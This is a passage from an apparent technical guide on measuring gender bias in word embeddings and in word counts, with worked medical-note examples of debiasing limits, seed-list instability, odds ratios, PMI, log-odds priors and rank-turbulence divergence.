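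Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give the most complete guarantee so far in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train one network to turn each vector into a code, and another to rebuild the vector from the code and the gender label. During training, they penalize any statistical dependence between the code and gender. They prove that if the code is independent of gender and the second network rebuilds every vector exactly, then the code keeps everything in the vector except information about gender, so no classifier could recover gender from the code alone.

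Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on real data may not reach either condition. In tests on biographies, their method hid gender while preserving information about profession better than earlier methods did, but the proof does not cover this experimental result.

The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of gender, which Simai and colleagues call idealised. Without that independence, no method can both erase gender completely and preserve the rest perfectly, although small departures from independence did little harm in their simulation. The result of He and colleagues also applies here. If gender and profession are associated, a code that is fully independent of gender but still informative about profession must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the profession. In ordinary text, subject matter is associated with gender.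 On Wikipedia, for example, "baseball" is associated with articles about men and "husband" with articles about women. Part of what a user wants to keep is therefore evidence of gender.

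## Why a word can look neutral as a vector and still be used unevenly

A topic can stand in for gender even when every word has a projection of zero. An invented example with three numbers per word shows how. The gender direction is (1, 0, 0), so only the first number counts as gender. The second number is high for words on a topic that comes up mostly in men's medical notes, such as prostate disease, and the third covers the rest of a word's meaning. After hard debiasing, two of the words have these vectors:

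| | Gender | Topic | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a drug | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Name of a condition | 0 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

Both words pass the usual test of neutrality. Both vectors also have a length of about one, so their cosine is roughly their dot product:

$$0 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.44 \approx 0.98$$

Suppose a hospital trains a model on past referrals to a specialist, and its doctors referred men more often than women with the same symptoms. The drug name appears mostly in men's notes, so the model learns to give the second number a positive weight, which makes the topic a proxy for gender. If that weight is 1, the drug name adds 0.8 to a patient's score, and the condition adds 0.9 even if it never appeared in the training notes.

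The two vectors don't show that the topic is a male one, and they could be exactly the same if women accounted for half the notes on it. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, suggest that the clusters Gonen and Goldberg found after debiasing may likewise reflect another shared feature, such as a type of occupation, that happens to correlate with gender stereotypes. An auditor has to look at the text to find out whether a topic correlates with gender.

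A word can score as neutral despite uneven use for at least six reasons. An auditor can often tell these reasons apart by changing one thing at a time, such as the word pairs or the training text.

### Similarity to "she" is not frequency in women's records

Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, ranked the words in a large collection of intensive-care notes by how unequally they occur in women's and men's notes. They also ranked the words by how strongly their vectors are associated with one gender in BERT, a 2018 language model that computes a word's vector from the text around it. "Husband" ranked 4th for unequal use but only 860th for its vector's association with gender.

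Both rankings can be right. "Husband" means a man, so a similarity measure ought to place it near "he". But when doctors write the word, it usually indicates a female patient, because most patients with husbands are women.

Subject matter, which contributed to the male lean of "CEO", can widen the gap between a word's vector and its use. Rekabsaz and colleagues found that "Ibn", which is Arabic for "son of" and appears in the names of many medieval physicians, was among the five context words that contributed most to the male lean of "physician" in Wikipedia. The similarity between "physician" and male words thus partly reflects the history of medicine, which is a poor guide to how often doctors' notes on men and women mention a physician.

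An auditor can recognise this cause by elimination if the gap remains when the vectors and the counts come from the same text and the word is common and has a single sense. Reading a few sentences that contain the word also helps. With "husband", the auditor would see that the word refers to someone other than the patient.

### The definitional pairs cover only part of how people write about a group

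A projection of zero on the she/he direction shows only that a word is neutral with respect to "she" and "he". In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) tested how far such results hold for other pairs. They took 320 occupations and the ten definitional pairs from the 2016 paper, and scored every occupation with one pair at a time in the Google News embedding. They used three scoring rules: a difference of cosines, a projection that leaves the word's vector at its original length, and a count of male- and female-leaning words among the 100 nearest neighbours.

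Under the projection rule, "surgeon" leans male when the word pair is she/he and female when it is woman/man. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten pairs under the cosine and projection rules, and fewer than 15% did under the neighbour count. Switching pairs moved an occupation's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores for common words in 66% to 71% of cases, depending on the rule.

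The geometry explains why. Zhang and colleagues found that the differences within the ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other. That is very high for an embedding, where the differences between random words average zero. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. A vector at right angles to one direction can still have a cosine with the other as large as

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.87$$

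A word can therefore be perfectly neutral by one pair and lean heavily by another.

The form of the word matters too, since "surgeon" leans male by cosine with she/he and "surgeons" leans female. Zhang and colleagues also checked 58 words for character traits, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", which a 1974 psychological inventory classes as socially desirable in men or in women. They measured how well the cosine rule agreed with the inventory using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.07 with woman/man and 0.45 with mother/father. An auditor who relied on woman/man would have missed most of these stereotypes.

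Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, seem to contradict this. They used 23 pairs and found that scores were generally consistent across them, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7 in most cases. Alpha, however, describes how steady the average over all the pairs is. In its standardised form, for $k$ pairs whose scores have an average correlation of $r$ with each other,

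$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.1 between them gives an alpha of 0.72. Both findings can therefore be right, because single pairs disagree a good deal but an average over many pairs is much steadier. The average may still miss anything that none of the pairs captures.

Other methods depend on lists of seed words, which researchers choose to stand for a group or an idea. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 such lists from 18 highly cited works and found that seven of the works reused seeds from earlier research. They then trained embeddings on book reviews and measured how close different lists of female words came to a list of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels but widely varying results for history and biography, so a scholar comparing the two genres could reach different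 conclusions with different lists.

Antoniak and Mimno also computed a gender direction from 8,888 *New York Times* articles published in the spring of 2016. One direction dominated when they used the original ten pairs, as in the 2016 paper, but none did when they shuffled the same words into different pairs. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) repeated this experiment and still found gendered words at the ends of the shuffled direction, but found none when the pairs consisted of random words.

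Even the correctly paired direction captured baseball as well as gender. The words at its female end were "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant", and the words at its male end were "his", "himself", "syndergaard", "baseball" and "pitching". (Noah Syndergaard was a pitcher for the New York Mets.) Subtracting this direction from a word's vector would remove some of the word's association with baseball along with its association with gender.

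Lists for other groups can be weaker still. Antoniak and Mimno tested a published pair of surname lists meant to represent Black and White Americans. "Harris" and "Robinson" were on both. The pair scored 0.05 on a scale where 1 means that the direction between two lists separates them as much as possible. We can learn almost nothing about race from a word's near-zero score on such a direction.

Lists of pronouns and family words can't capture some differences in word use. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, analysed 1.8 million notes from a large US hospital. Physicians wrote more about women's emotions and more about men's scientific and bodily diagnoses. They also wrote less about Black and Asian patients' pain than about White patients' pain. The word "pain" doesn't name a group and isn't in any definitional pair.

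To check for this cause, an auditor can score the word again with pairs that the debiasing did not use. If the score moves away from zero, the original pairs were too narrow. If it stays at zero but the counts are still uneven, the auditor should look at the themes of the unevenly used words, such as emotion or pain, because adding more pronouns will not help.

### The vectors come from other text

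Hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, is more common in women. In the intensive-care notes, "hypothyroidism" was the 12th most unevenly used word, but it ranked 17,831st by its BERT vector. General language models learn from sources such as Wikipedia, where an article on the thyroid mostly explains hormones and symptoms. Hospital notes record which patients have the condition, so a vector that accurately reflects the word's use in general text can still miss its uneven use in the notes.

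Minot and colleagues chose the general model partly to illustrate this mismatch. For practical work, they advise comparing the counts with the model that the final system will use. In a hospital, that might be Clinical BERT, which was trained further on clinical notes. If switching from the general model to Clinical BERT sharply changes the score of "hypothyroidism", the training text was at least part of the cause.

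The switch has its own difficulties. Minot and colleagues found it hard to build meaningful lists of gendered words from technical language, which made their similarity measure less useful in Clinical BERT. The consistency of a word list can also vary between corpora. Du and colleagues scored a standard list of eight mathematics words in embeddings trained on two internet forums. The results were consistent on the science forum, but on the history forum their consistency was low and depended heavily on the method.

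A word list can also measure something unintended. The list of unpleasant words that many studies borrow from WEAT includes "cancer". Antoniak and Mimno point out that this word may be more frequent for certain groups in some collections. In medical notes, a link between a group and "unpleasantness" might then reflect diagnoses rather than attitudes.

### One vector for several senses

In the intensive-care notes, "f" is the third most unevenly used word, because doctors use it to give a patient's sex, but it ranks 6,288th by its BERT vector. In general text the letter can also be an initial, a school grade or a unit of temperature, and a vector that reflects all of these uses will hardly lean towards women. "Cervical" is another likely case, since it can refer to the neck or to the cervix.

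A fixed vector for an ambiguous word is roughly an average of its senses, weighted by how common each one is. Take "discharge", with invented figures. Nine times in ten it means leaving hospital, and this sense has no gender lean. The rest of the time it is a symptom that doctors record mostly for women, with a projection of 0.40. The blended projection is

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.04$$

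which looks neutral. But counting has the same weakness. If women's notes contain half of the uses in the first sense and 90% of the uses as a symptom, they contain 54% of all uses (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90%). The word looks nearly even by both measures, although one of its senses is very uneven.

The remedy is to separate the senses before scoring or counting, by reading a sample of sentences or by sorting the occurrences by the words around them. If the scores for the separate senses differ clearly, the original zero was an average. Ambiguous words can also distort the gender direction. In Dutch, "zij" means both "she" and "they", and "haar" means both "her" and "hair". Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, left both words out when they computed a gender direction for a Dutch model.

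### Rare and technical words

A program learns a word's vector from the contexts the word appears in, so a word with few contexts gets a poor vector. To test one consequence of this, Du and colleagues trained each embedding 32 times on the same text from different random starting points and checked whether the bias scores stayed the same. When they trained word2vec on Wikipedia articles, 0.01% of words on a list of 10,000 common words had poor reliability, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary.

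That is a tenfold increase, but it still affects only one word in a thousand. Random training noise therefore seems a minor problem for most words. The test is lenient, though, because every run used the same sentences. A word that occurs five times, the minimum in this experiment, may get nearly the same vector in all 32 runs, and that vector may still reflect only the five sentences that happened to be in the corpus. A stricter check is to retrain on resampled versions of the corpus, as Antoniak and Mimno did 20 times for each of their corpora. If a word's score changes sign from one sample to the next, a value near zero is not evidence that the word is neutral.

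Models such as BERT split unfamiliar words into pieces, which creates a further problem for technical words. Minot and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces, but the fragments of a brand name such as "flomax" may carry little information about the drug. They also compared 163,539 words from the notes with lists of male and female words. Everyday words had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the closer list, and medical terms about 0.6.

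A word can therefore score zero for two different reasons. An everyday word with a cosine of 0.90 to both lists of gendered words has a difference of zero, and so does a medical term with a cosine of 0.60 to both. The medical term may just be far from all the gendered words, so we can learn little from the score about how doctors use it. An auditor should look at both similarities before subtracting one from the other. The absolute values need some caution, because Minot and colleagues warn that cosines from BERT can be rather arbitrary.

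Training settings can push all the bias scores in an embedding towards zero. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings on the same sample of Wikipedia and found that the direct-bias score fell as they increased the number of numbers in each vector. They attribute this to cosine similarity itself, because arbitrary pairs of words also became less similar. The ranking of occupations by bias was fairly stable once each vector had at least 128 numbers. In an embedding that hasn't been debiased, an auditor can therefore compare a word's bias with that of random words in the same embedding, which is safer than using a fixed threshold.

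### A word on its own and a word in a sentence

BERT can in principle distinguish "f" for "female" from "f" for "Fahrenheit", but only if its input includes the surrounding words. Minot and colleagues fed it each word alone. They had also tried placing the words in template sentences, but decided that the vectors did not differ enough to justify the change. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) lists the template, the seed words and the way of extracting a word's vector among the main choices that can affect such measurements.

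Klein and colleagues tested whether a sentence that names a woman moves the vectors of its other words towards the female side, using a BERT model that they trained from scratch on Dutch books. They first collected the model's vectors for clearly gendered words in real sentences, and trained a linear classifier that told the male words from the female ones with over 92% accuracy. They used the classifier's weights as a gender direction.

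Next they generated 5,148 short sentences, such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), and projected the vector of the job word onto this direction. They counted a result as correct if the job word fell on the side that matched the gender of the person in the sentence. They classed a job as stereotypically female if women made up more than half of its workforce in Dutch labour statistics, and as stereotypically male otherwise. Many Dutch job words have a female form, such as "verpleegster" for a female nurse, alongside a neutral one, such as "verpleger".

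| Person and job word | Job matches the stereotype | Job goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Man, neutral form | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, neutral form | 60% | 9% |
| Woman, female form | 97% | 83% |

Across all sentences, accuracy was 82.5% when the job matched the stereotype and 43.7% when it didn't. For neutral forms, whether the sentence was about a man or a woman made almost no difference to how often the job word fell on the male side. For stereotypically male jobs, it did so in 93% of sentences about men and 91% of those about women. For stereotypically female jobs, it did so in 40% of both.

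The experiment used only one small model, a single linear direction and very short sentences, and Klein and colleagues did not test the vectors in a practical task. They counted only which side of zero each vector fell on, so some vectors may have moved towards the female side without crossing zero. The scoring formula also leaves out a constant that the classifier adds, so the border between the two sides may be slightly misplaced.

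Still, the result matters for audits. If a job word has nearly the same vector in sentences about women and about men, the vector carries little information about whom the text describes, so a score based on it will not show that the word occurs mostly in text about one group. Testing words in templates may therefore be no better than testing them alone. A better check is to score the word's vector in real sentences from women's and men's texts and compare these scores with that of the isolated word. If they clearly differ, the isolated score was misleading.

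### Words that look gendered but are used evenly

A word can also lean strongly as a vector and still be used evenly. In the invented example with three numbers per word, "maternal" might have the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its projection on the gender direction is 0.6, a strong lean. But doctors write the word in family histories ("a maternal uncle had diabetes"), and it might appear in 200 of every 10,000 notes for women and men alike. Its presence would then not help predict the patient's sex. Removing the 0.6 would not make its use any more even, and would blur the difference between "maternal" and "paternal". In the real notes, "grandmother" follows much the same pattern.

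Grammar can have a similar effect. In Spanish, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine, and the articles and adjectives used with them must agree in gender. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, explain that such patterns make the vectors of ordinary objects look gendered. Literary habits add to this, since writers often link the moon with softness and the sun with strength. These patterns don't imply that texts about women mention the moon more often. An auditor working in Spanish or French can test for the effect by scoring many nouns that name objects. If grammatically feminine nouns score toward one gender and masculine nouns toward the other, the measure is picking up grammar.

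In English, an embedding can also exaggerate a real gender association. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender association of words in the training text with their association in the embedding. For "nurse", the value was −0.190 in the text and −1.047 in the embedding, where negative means female, so the association was more than five times as strong in the embedding. They attribute the increase to second-order associations.

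## Measuring differences in use in the text itself

Researchers could tell that an embedding exaggerated the association between "nurse" and women fivefold only because they had also measured that association in the training text. Measuring word use in text doesn't require vectors, but an auditor has to decide which text to count, how to tell whom it is about, and what to treat as one observation. A poor decision on any of these can distort the result more than the choice of formula.

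### Which text to count

A hospital auditing a system that reads medical notes can count words in its own notes, in the developer's training text, or in both. Counts from the notes show which words could act as proxies for a patient's sex once the system is running. Counts from the training text help explain the associations the model had before it read any of the notes. An auditor with time for only one should usually choose the notes, because the hospital already has them and because a word used more often for one sex can affect a decision only if the system reads it.

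Training text is much harder to examine, since it is enormous and often secret. Free tools exist for searching published corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes one that covers ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. It counts the documents that contain a word or a combination of words, such as "nurse" and "she". For nearly every corpus, the paper also lists a model trained on it. Pythia, for example, was trained on the Pile, a public collection of 211 million documents. Six of the ten corpora only approximate the text used in training, because the original data are private or differ from the public version.

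*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a faster index, which covers 5 trillion tokens and counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so all occurrences of a phrase are side by side. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) shrinks the index to 7% of the usual size and provides a web page for searches.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran into some problems with such counts in *Counting Clues*, where they used infini-gram to count how often symptoms occur near diagnoses. A word has different tokens if it starts with a capital or follows a space, so they searched for at least four forms of most terms. The tool finds two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other, and it estimates the count if either term occurs more than 500,000 times. "She" and "he" occur far more often than that in any corpus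 of this size, so counts that pair a word with a pronoun will be estimates. Exact searches also miss synonyms. "Throbbing headache" never occurred near "hypertensive emergency", although other names for the same kind of headache did.

Duplicates are another problem. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model, are copies of others. In the Pile the share is over 60%, partly because its makers repeated some sources on purpose. An auditor studying how people write should count each document once, but one studying what a model was trained on should keep the copies. Even then the count may be slightly off. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) points out that developers feed text to a model in blocks of fixed length, which often split a document, so two words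 from one document may never have reached the model together.

Another tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), takes an answer from the open model OLMo and finds phrases in it that also appear in the model's training data. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens, usually within five seconds. An auditor could use it to find documents that contain a stereotyped phrase. But OLMoTrace favours long, unusual phrases and retrieves at most ten documents for each, so it can't show how much more often a word occurs in text about women. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not mean the document caused the answer.

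When the training data are closed, the developer can still run the searches. Liu and colleagues note that their system works for any model whose provider has the data, and a provider could publish word counts without releasing the text. Otherwise, an auditor can count words in an open corpus instead. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, using the Pile for models such as Llama 2 and Mistral and arguing that its size and diversity make it a reasonable approximation. That seems fair for common words but less convincing for a technical term, whose count may depend on whether the developer included one particular medical website. If the gap has the same direction in several open corpora, the closed one probably shares it, but the auditor has inferred this rather than measured it.

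### How to tell whom a text is about

Suppose a drug's name appears in 60 of 1,000 notes on men and 5 of 1,000 notes on women. These counts require sorting the notes by sex. The most direct way is to use the patient's sex as labeled in the record, as Minot and colleagues did with intensive-care notes. Labels can be wrong, and many systems offer only two options, but a label doesn't depend on the wording of the note.

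Random errors in the labels make a gap look smaller. If one in ten notes in each group belongs in the other, the drug will appear in 5.45% of the notes labeled as men's (0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 0.5%) and 1.05% of those labeled as women's, so a twelvefold difference will look about fivefold. An auditor who finds no gap should therefore check how accurate the labels were.

When gender isn't labelled, researchers often infer it from names, and the errors are unlikely to be random. In *The Resume Paradox*, Minot, Maier and colleagues (2023) could not check the accuracy of the genders they inferred. They cite evidence that some gender classifiers are less accurate for certain racial and ethnic groups. More errors in those groups would hide more of any real gender gap.

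The remaining option is to look for gendered words near the word being measured. This works on any text, including a web crawl with no information about people, but it measures co-occurrence with gendered words rather than use in text about women or men. Belem and colleagues found that about 66% of words in the Pile occurred at least once within a ten-word window of "he" and 44% within one of "she", but only 42% occurred with both. Their score is undefined for the rest, so it leaves out words that occur with only one of the pronouns, some of which may be used very unevenly. Stray Spanish text may have inflated the figure for "he", which is a form of the Spanish verb "to have".

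The choice of gendered words matters as much here as it does for vectors. When Belem and colleagues replaced she/he with wife/husband or girlfriend/boyfriend, the new rankings of words were partly the reverse of those from several other pairs, probably because "husband" often appears in text about women, as it did in the medical notes. They could also score fewer words, with wife/husband covering 16% of the English vocabulary they had prepared, compared with 46% for she/he.

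Still, counts of the words near a group's name are often the only measure available for groups other than women and men. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the corpus of that name, looked at which words appear in the same sentence as terms for religions and races, as well as "he" and "she".

### Documents, people or occurrences

A note that mentions a drug eight times can count as one note or as eight occurrences. Counting occurrences gives long and repetitive texts more influence, while counting documents ignores emphasis. Counting sentences is a possible compromise. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) counted the sentences that contained at least one female pronoun in the training text of several language models. It also counted "they" separately, a pronoun that most studies of this kind leave out.

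For text about patients or job applicants, the person is often the best unit to count. Suppose the 1,000 notes on men cover 100 patients with ten notes each, and the 1,000 notes on women cover 100 patients in the same way. The 60 notes on men that name the drug could all come from six patients, and the five on women from one. The dataset would then have 2,000 notes but only seven patients whose notes name the drug. Doctors also copy text from one note to the next, so a patient's tenth note adds little to the first nine.

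### The odds ratio

The simplest measure of a difference in use compares the odds that a text contains a word. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of men's notes with and without it, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers for women. Then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means equal use. For the drug, the odds ratio is (60/940) / (5/995), or about 12.7. This is slightly larger than the ratio of the two rates, which is 12, and the two ratios get closer as a word gets rarer.

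To see how far chance could have affected the figure, the auditor takes its natural logarithm and computes a standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{d}}$$

Here the logarithm is 2.54 and the standard error is 0.47. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 5.1 to 31.8. So the drug is clearly more common in men's notes, but the data are compatible with a fivefold to thirtyfold difference in odds. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the term $1/c$, because only five women's notes mention the drug, so collecting more notes on men would hardly narrow the interval.

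The formula assumes that every observation is independent. If the notes come from six of 100 men and one of 100 women, the odds ratio by patient is 6.3, with an interval from 0.75 to 53. The interval includes 1, so the difference is no longer reliable when patients are counted instead of notes.

The odds ratio is also not usable when a count is zero. If no woman's note mentioned the drug, for example, the ratio would be infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to all four counts, which gives an odds ratio of 129 and an interval of roughly 8 to 2,100. The lower end of the interval is informative, but the estimate of 129 depends heavily on the 0.5.

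### Pointwise mutual information

Studies of co-occurrence usually start from PMI. For a word $w$ and a set of gendered words $A$,

$$\text{PMI}(w, A) = \log \frac{p(w, A)}{p(w)\,p(A)}$$

where $p(w, A)$ is the probability of finding them together within a chosen distance. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measure gender bias as the PMI of a word with female terms ($A$) minus its PMI with male terms ($B$). The word's overall frequency $p(w)$ cancels out, leaving

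$$\text{PMI}(w, A) - \text{PMI}(w, B) = \log \frac{p(w \mid A)}{p(w \mid B)}$$

Unlike a difference between cosines, this measure has a plain meaning. In Wikipedia the value for "nurse" is 1.316, so "nurse" is $e^{1.316} \approx 3.73$ times as likely to appear near a female term as near a male one.

When the word is rare in both contexts, the difference in PMI nearly equals the log odds ratio. For the drug, the difference in PMI is 2.48 and the log odds ratio is 2.54. Valentini and colleagues therefore use the standard error of the log odds ratio, which for a rare word is approximately $\sqrt{1/f_A + 1/f_B}$, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the numbers of times the word occurs near female and male terms.

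Valentini and colleagues compared this test with the kind of shuffling test used in embedding studies. For each occupation, they shuffled the gendered terms between the female and male lists and recomputed the bias from word2vec vectors. The word2vec bias differed significantly from zero for only the two occupations with the strongest female lean, while the bias measured with PMI and the odds ratio did so for most occupations. They conclude that shuffling has too little power when the lists are short, as it does here with eight words in each. But the tests also measure different things. Shuffling tests whether the result depends on how the gendered words are assigned to the lists, whereas the odds-ratio test takes the lists as given and tests whether the counts could be due to chance. Co-occurrences within an article are also not independent, so the odds-ratio intervals are probably too narrow.

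PMI's main practical weakness is that it handles sparse data poorly. A word that never occurs near a female term has no score, and the measure treats "physician" and "doctor" as unrelated. Vectors handle this better because they draw on the contexts that synonyms share. Valentini and colleagues suggest adding synonyms and other forms of a word to the lists, but someone has to think of them first, as the headache example shows.

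### Log-odds with a prior

A list of words sorted by odds ratio usually has rare words at the top, since a word that occurs three times in one group's texts and never in the other's has an infinite ratio. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, dealt with this by first assuming that both groups use each word at the same rate, then moving away from that assumption only as far as the counts justify. They tested their methods on US Senate speeches, comparing women with men and one party with the other.

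The assumption enters the calculation as imaginary occurrences, known as a Dirichlet prior, which the program adds to each group's real ones. For a word $w$, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the numbers of times it occurs in the two groups' texts, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the total numbers of words in those texts, all with the imaginary occurrences included. The score is the logarithm of an odds ratio,

$$\delta_w = \log \frac{x_1}{T_1 - x_1} - \log \frac{x_2}{T_2 - x_2}$$

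and its variance is approximately

$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2}$$

Dividing $\delta_w$ by $\sigma$ gives a z-score, by which researchers normally rank the words.

In an invented example, each group has a million words of text and 100,000 imaginary words, divided in proportion to each word's overall frequency. A common word occurs 600 times in men's text and 400 times in women's, so it gets 50 imaginary occurrences in each. Its score is log(650/450), or 0.37, and its z-score is 6.0. A rare word occurs three times in men's text and never in women's, so it gets 0.15 imaginary occurrences in each. Its score is higher, at 3.0, but its z-score is only 1.2. Ranking by z-score puts the common word first, which is right for finding reliable differences. An auditor looking for proxies should also check $\delta_w$, because the z-score rises with a word's frequency, and a modest gap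 in a common word can outrank a huge gap in a less common one.

The weight of the prior usually gets too little attention. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016), which looked for words typical of female and male streamers, set the imaginary counts equal to the word counts in a background corpus. If the background in the invented case had ten million words, the common word would get 5,000 imaginary occurrences and its z-score would fall from 6.0 to 1.9. At the other extreme, *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared a language model's suggestions for Asian women with those for White men, using a prior whose imaginary counts add up to one word. This prevents division by zero but does almost nothing to keep rare words from getting extreme scores. The paper's score of 3.77 for "rice" corresponds to an odds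 ratio of about 43, and a reader needs the raw counts to judge how reliable that is.

Some researchers also remove rare words before comparing groups. *The Knesset Corpus* (2024) compared speeches by women and men in Israel's parliament and kept only words that each gender used more than 30 times. This rule removes noise, but it also excludes any word that one group hardly uses. It would have excluded the drug, which had 60 mentions in men's notes but only five in women's. Setting a minimum for the two groups combined avoids this problem.

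### Rank-turbulence divergence

RTD compares a word's position in two frequency lists instead of its rates. Dodds, Minot and colleagues (2020), in *Allotaxonometry and rank-turbulence divergence*, prefer ranks because they are easy to interpret and because rates for rare words are hard to estimate from a sample. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the word's ranks in the two texts, its contribution before normalisation is

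$$\frac{\alpha + 1}{\alpha} \left| \frac{1}{r_1^{\alpha}} - \frac{1}{r_2^{\alpha}} \right|^{1/(\alpha + 1)}$$

The user sets $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1/3$ the factor in front is 4 and the outer exponent is 3/4. A word that ranks 495th in one text and 5,114th in the other then contributes

$$4 \times \left| 0.1264 - 0.0580 \right|^{3/4} \approx 0.53$$

A word that ranks 10,607th in one list and 7,872nd in the other contributes about 0.07. The ranks differ by 2,735 places, but that difference matters little so far down the lists.

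The parameter $\alpha$ decides how much common words count relative to rare ones. Dodds and colleagues compared Twitter on the day after the 2016 US presidential election with Twitter on the day after the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville. "Trump" went from 11th to 60th and "Charlottesville" from 67,220th to 113th. Their contributions before normalisation work out as follows:

| $\alpha$ | "Trump" | "Charlottesville" |
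|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1.70 | 6.39 |
| 1/3 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Infinity (limit) | 0.091 | 0.009 |

When the parameter is zero, a word's contribution is the absolute log of the ratio of its two ranks, so rare words that become common dominate the list. At infinity, the contribution is 1 divided by the better of the two ranks, so words like "the" dominate if their ranks differ at all. Dodds and colleagues chose 1/3 for Twitter because the resulting list looked balanced to them. An auditor who uses that value should check whether the important words stay near the top at other values, such as 1/6 and 1/2.

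Words with the same count each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. A word missing from one text has a count of zero there and ties for last with the other missing words, so ranking it doesn't require adding imaginary occurrences to its count.

To get the divergence between the texts as a whole, the program adds up the contributions and divides by the total that the same two lists would produce if they had no words in common. With $N_1$ and $N_2$ different words in the two texts, that total is

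$$\mathcal{N} = \frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha} \left( \sum_{w \in R_1} \left| \frac{1}{r_{w,1}^{\alpha}} - \frac{1}{(N_1 + \frac{1}{2}N_2)^{\alpha}} \right|^{\frac{1}{\alpha+1}} + \sum_{w \in R_2} \left| \frac{1}{(N_2 + \frac{1}{2}N_1)^{\alpha}} - \frac{1}{r_{w,2}^{\alpha}} \right|^{\frac{1}{\alpha+1}} \right)$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two texts' word lists. The paper's general formula has $R_1$ under both sums, evidently a slip, since the version for $\alpha = 0$ has $R_2$ under the second. The result ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for texts with no shared words. Normalising divides every contribution by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of the words, but an auditor needs it to compare totals from different pairs of texts.

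RTD suits a first look at a large vocabulary, and *A suite of allotaxonometric tools for the comparison of complex systems* (St-Onge, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) provides software for it in Matlab, JavaScript and Python. But the formula gives no interval or p-value. A word's contribution also has no sign, so the auditor has to compare the ranks to see which group uses the word more. And a value of 0.53 has no direct meaning, unlike "12 times as often". A sensible approach is to find candidate words with RTD or log-odds, then report an odds ratio with its interval for each one that matters.

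### Testing thousands of words at once

If an auditor tests 10,000 words that both groups use equally, about 500 will show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. The strictest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.000005 here. The difference for the drug would still be significant if each note counts as one observation, because its p-value is then about 0.00000006. If each patient counts as one observation, the p-value is about 0.09, and the difference would not be significant even without a correction.

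The strict correction discards many real differences. Valentini and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is meant to keep the share of false findings among the selected words to at most about 5% on average. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than $0.05\,k/m$, where $k$ is its place in the list, and keeps every word up to that point. This method is usually better for making a first list of candidates, since a person will look at the words anyway.

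Large corpora have the opposite problem, because almost any difference in them is statistically significant. If a word appears in 50,500 of a million men's notes and 49,500 of a million women's, the p-value is about 0.001 but the odds ratio is only 1.02. An auditor should set a minimum effect size as well as a significance threshold.

The words at the top of a long list also tend to look more unevenly used than they are, because they got there partly by chance. Counting them again in new text corrects for this. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, builds in such a check by computing log-odds z-scores on two datasets and ranking each word by its lower score, so a word must stand out in both to rank highly. An auditor could do the same with notes from two hospitals.

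### When diagnosis or topic explains the gap

A difference in use often has an innocent-looking explanation. Suppose that the drug treats a urinary condition, and that the condition is the subject of 100 of the men's notes but only six of the women's:

| | Men's notes naming the drug | Women's notes naming the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 58 of 100 | 3 of 6 |
| Condition absent | 2 of 900 | 2 of 994 |
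| All notes | 60 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 |

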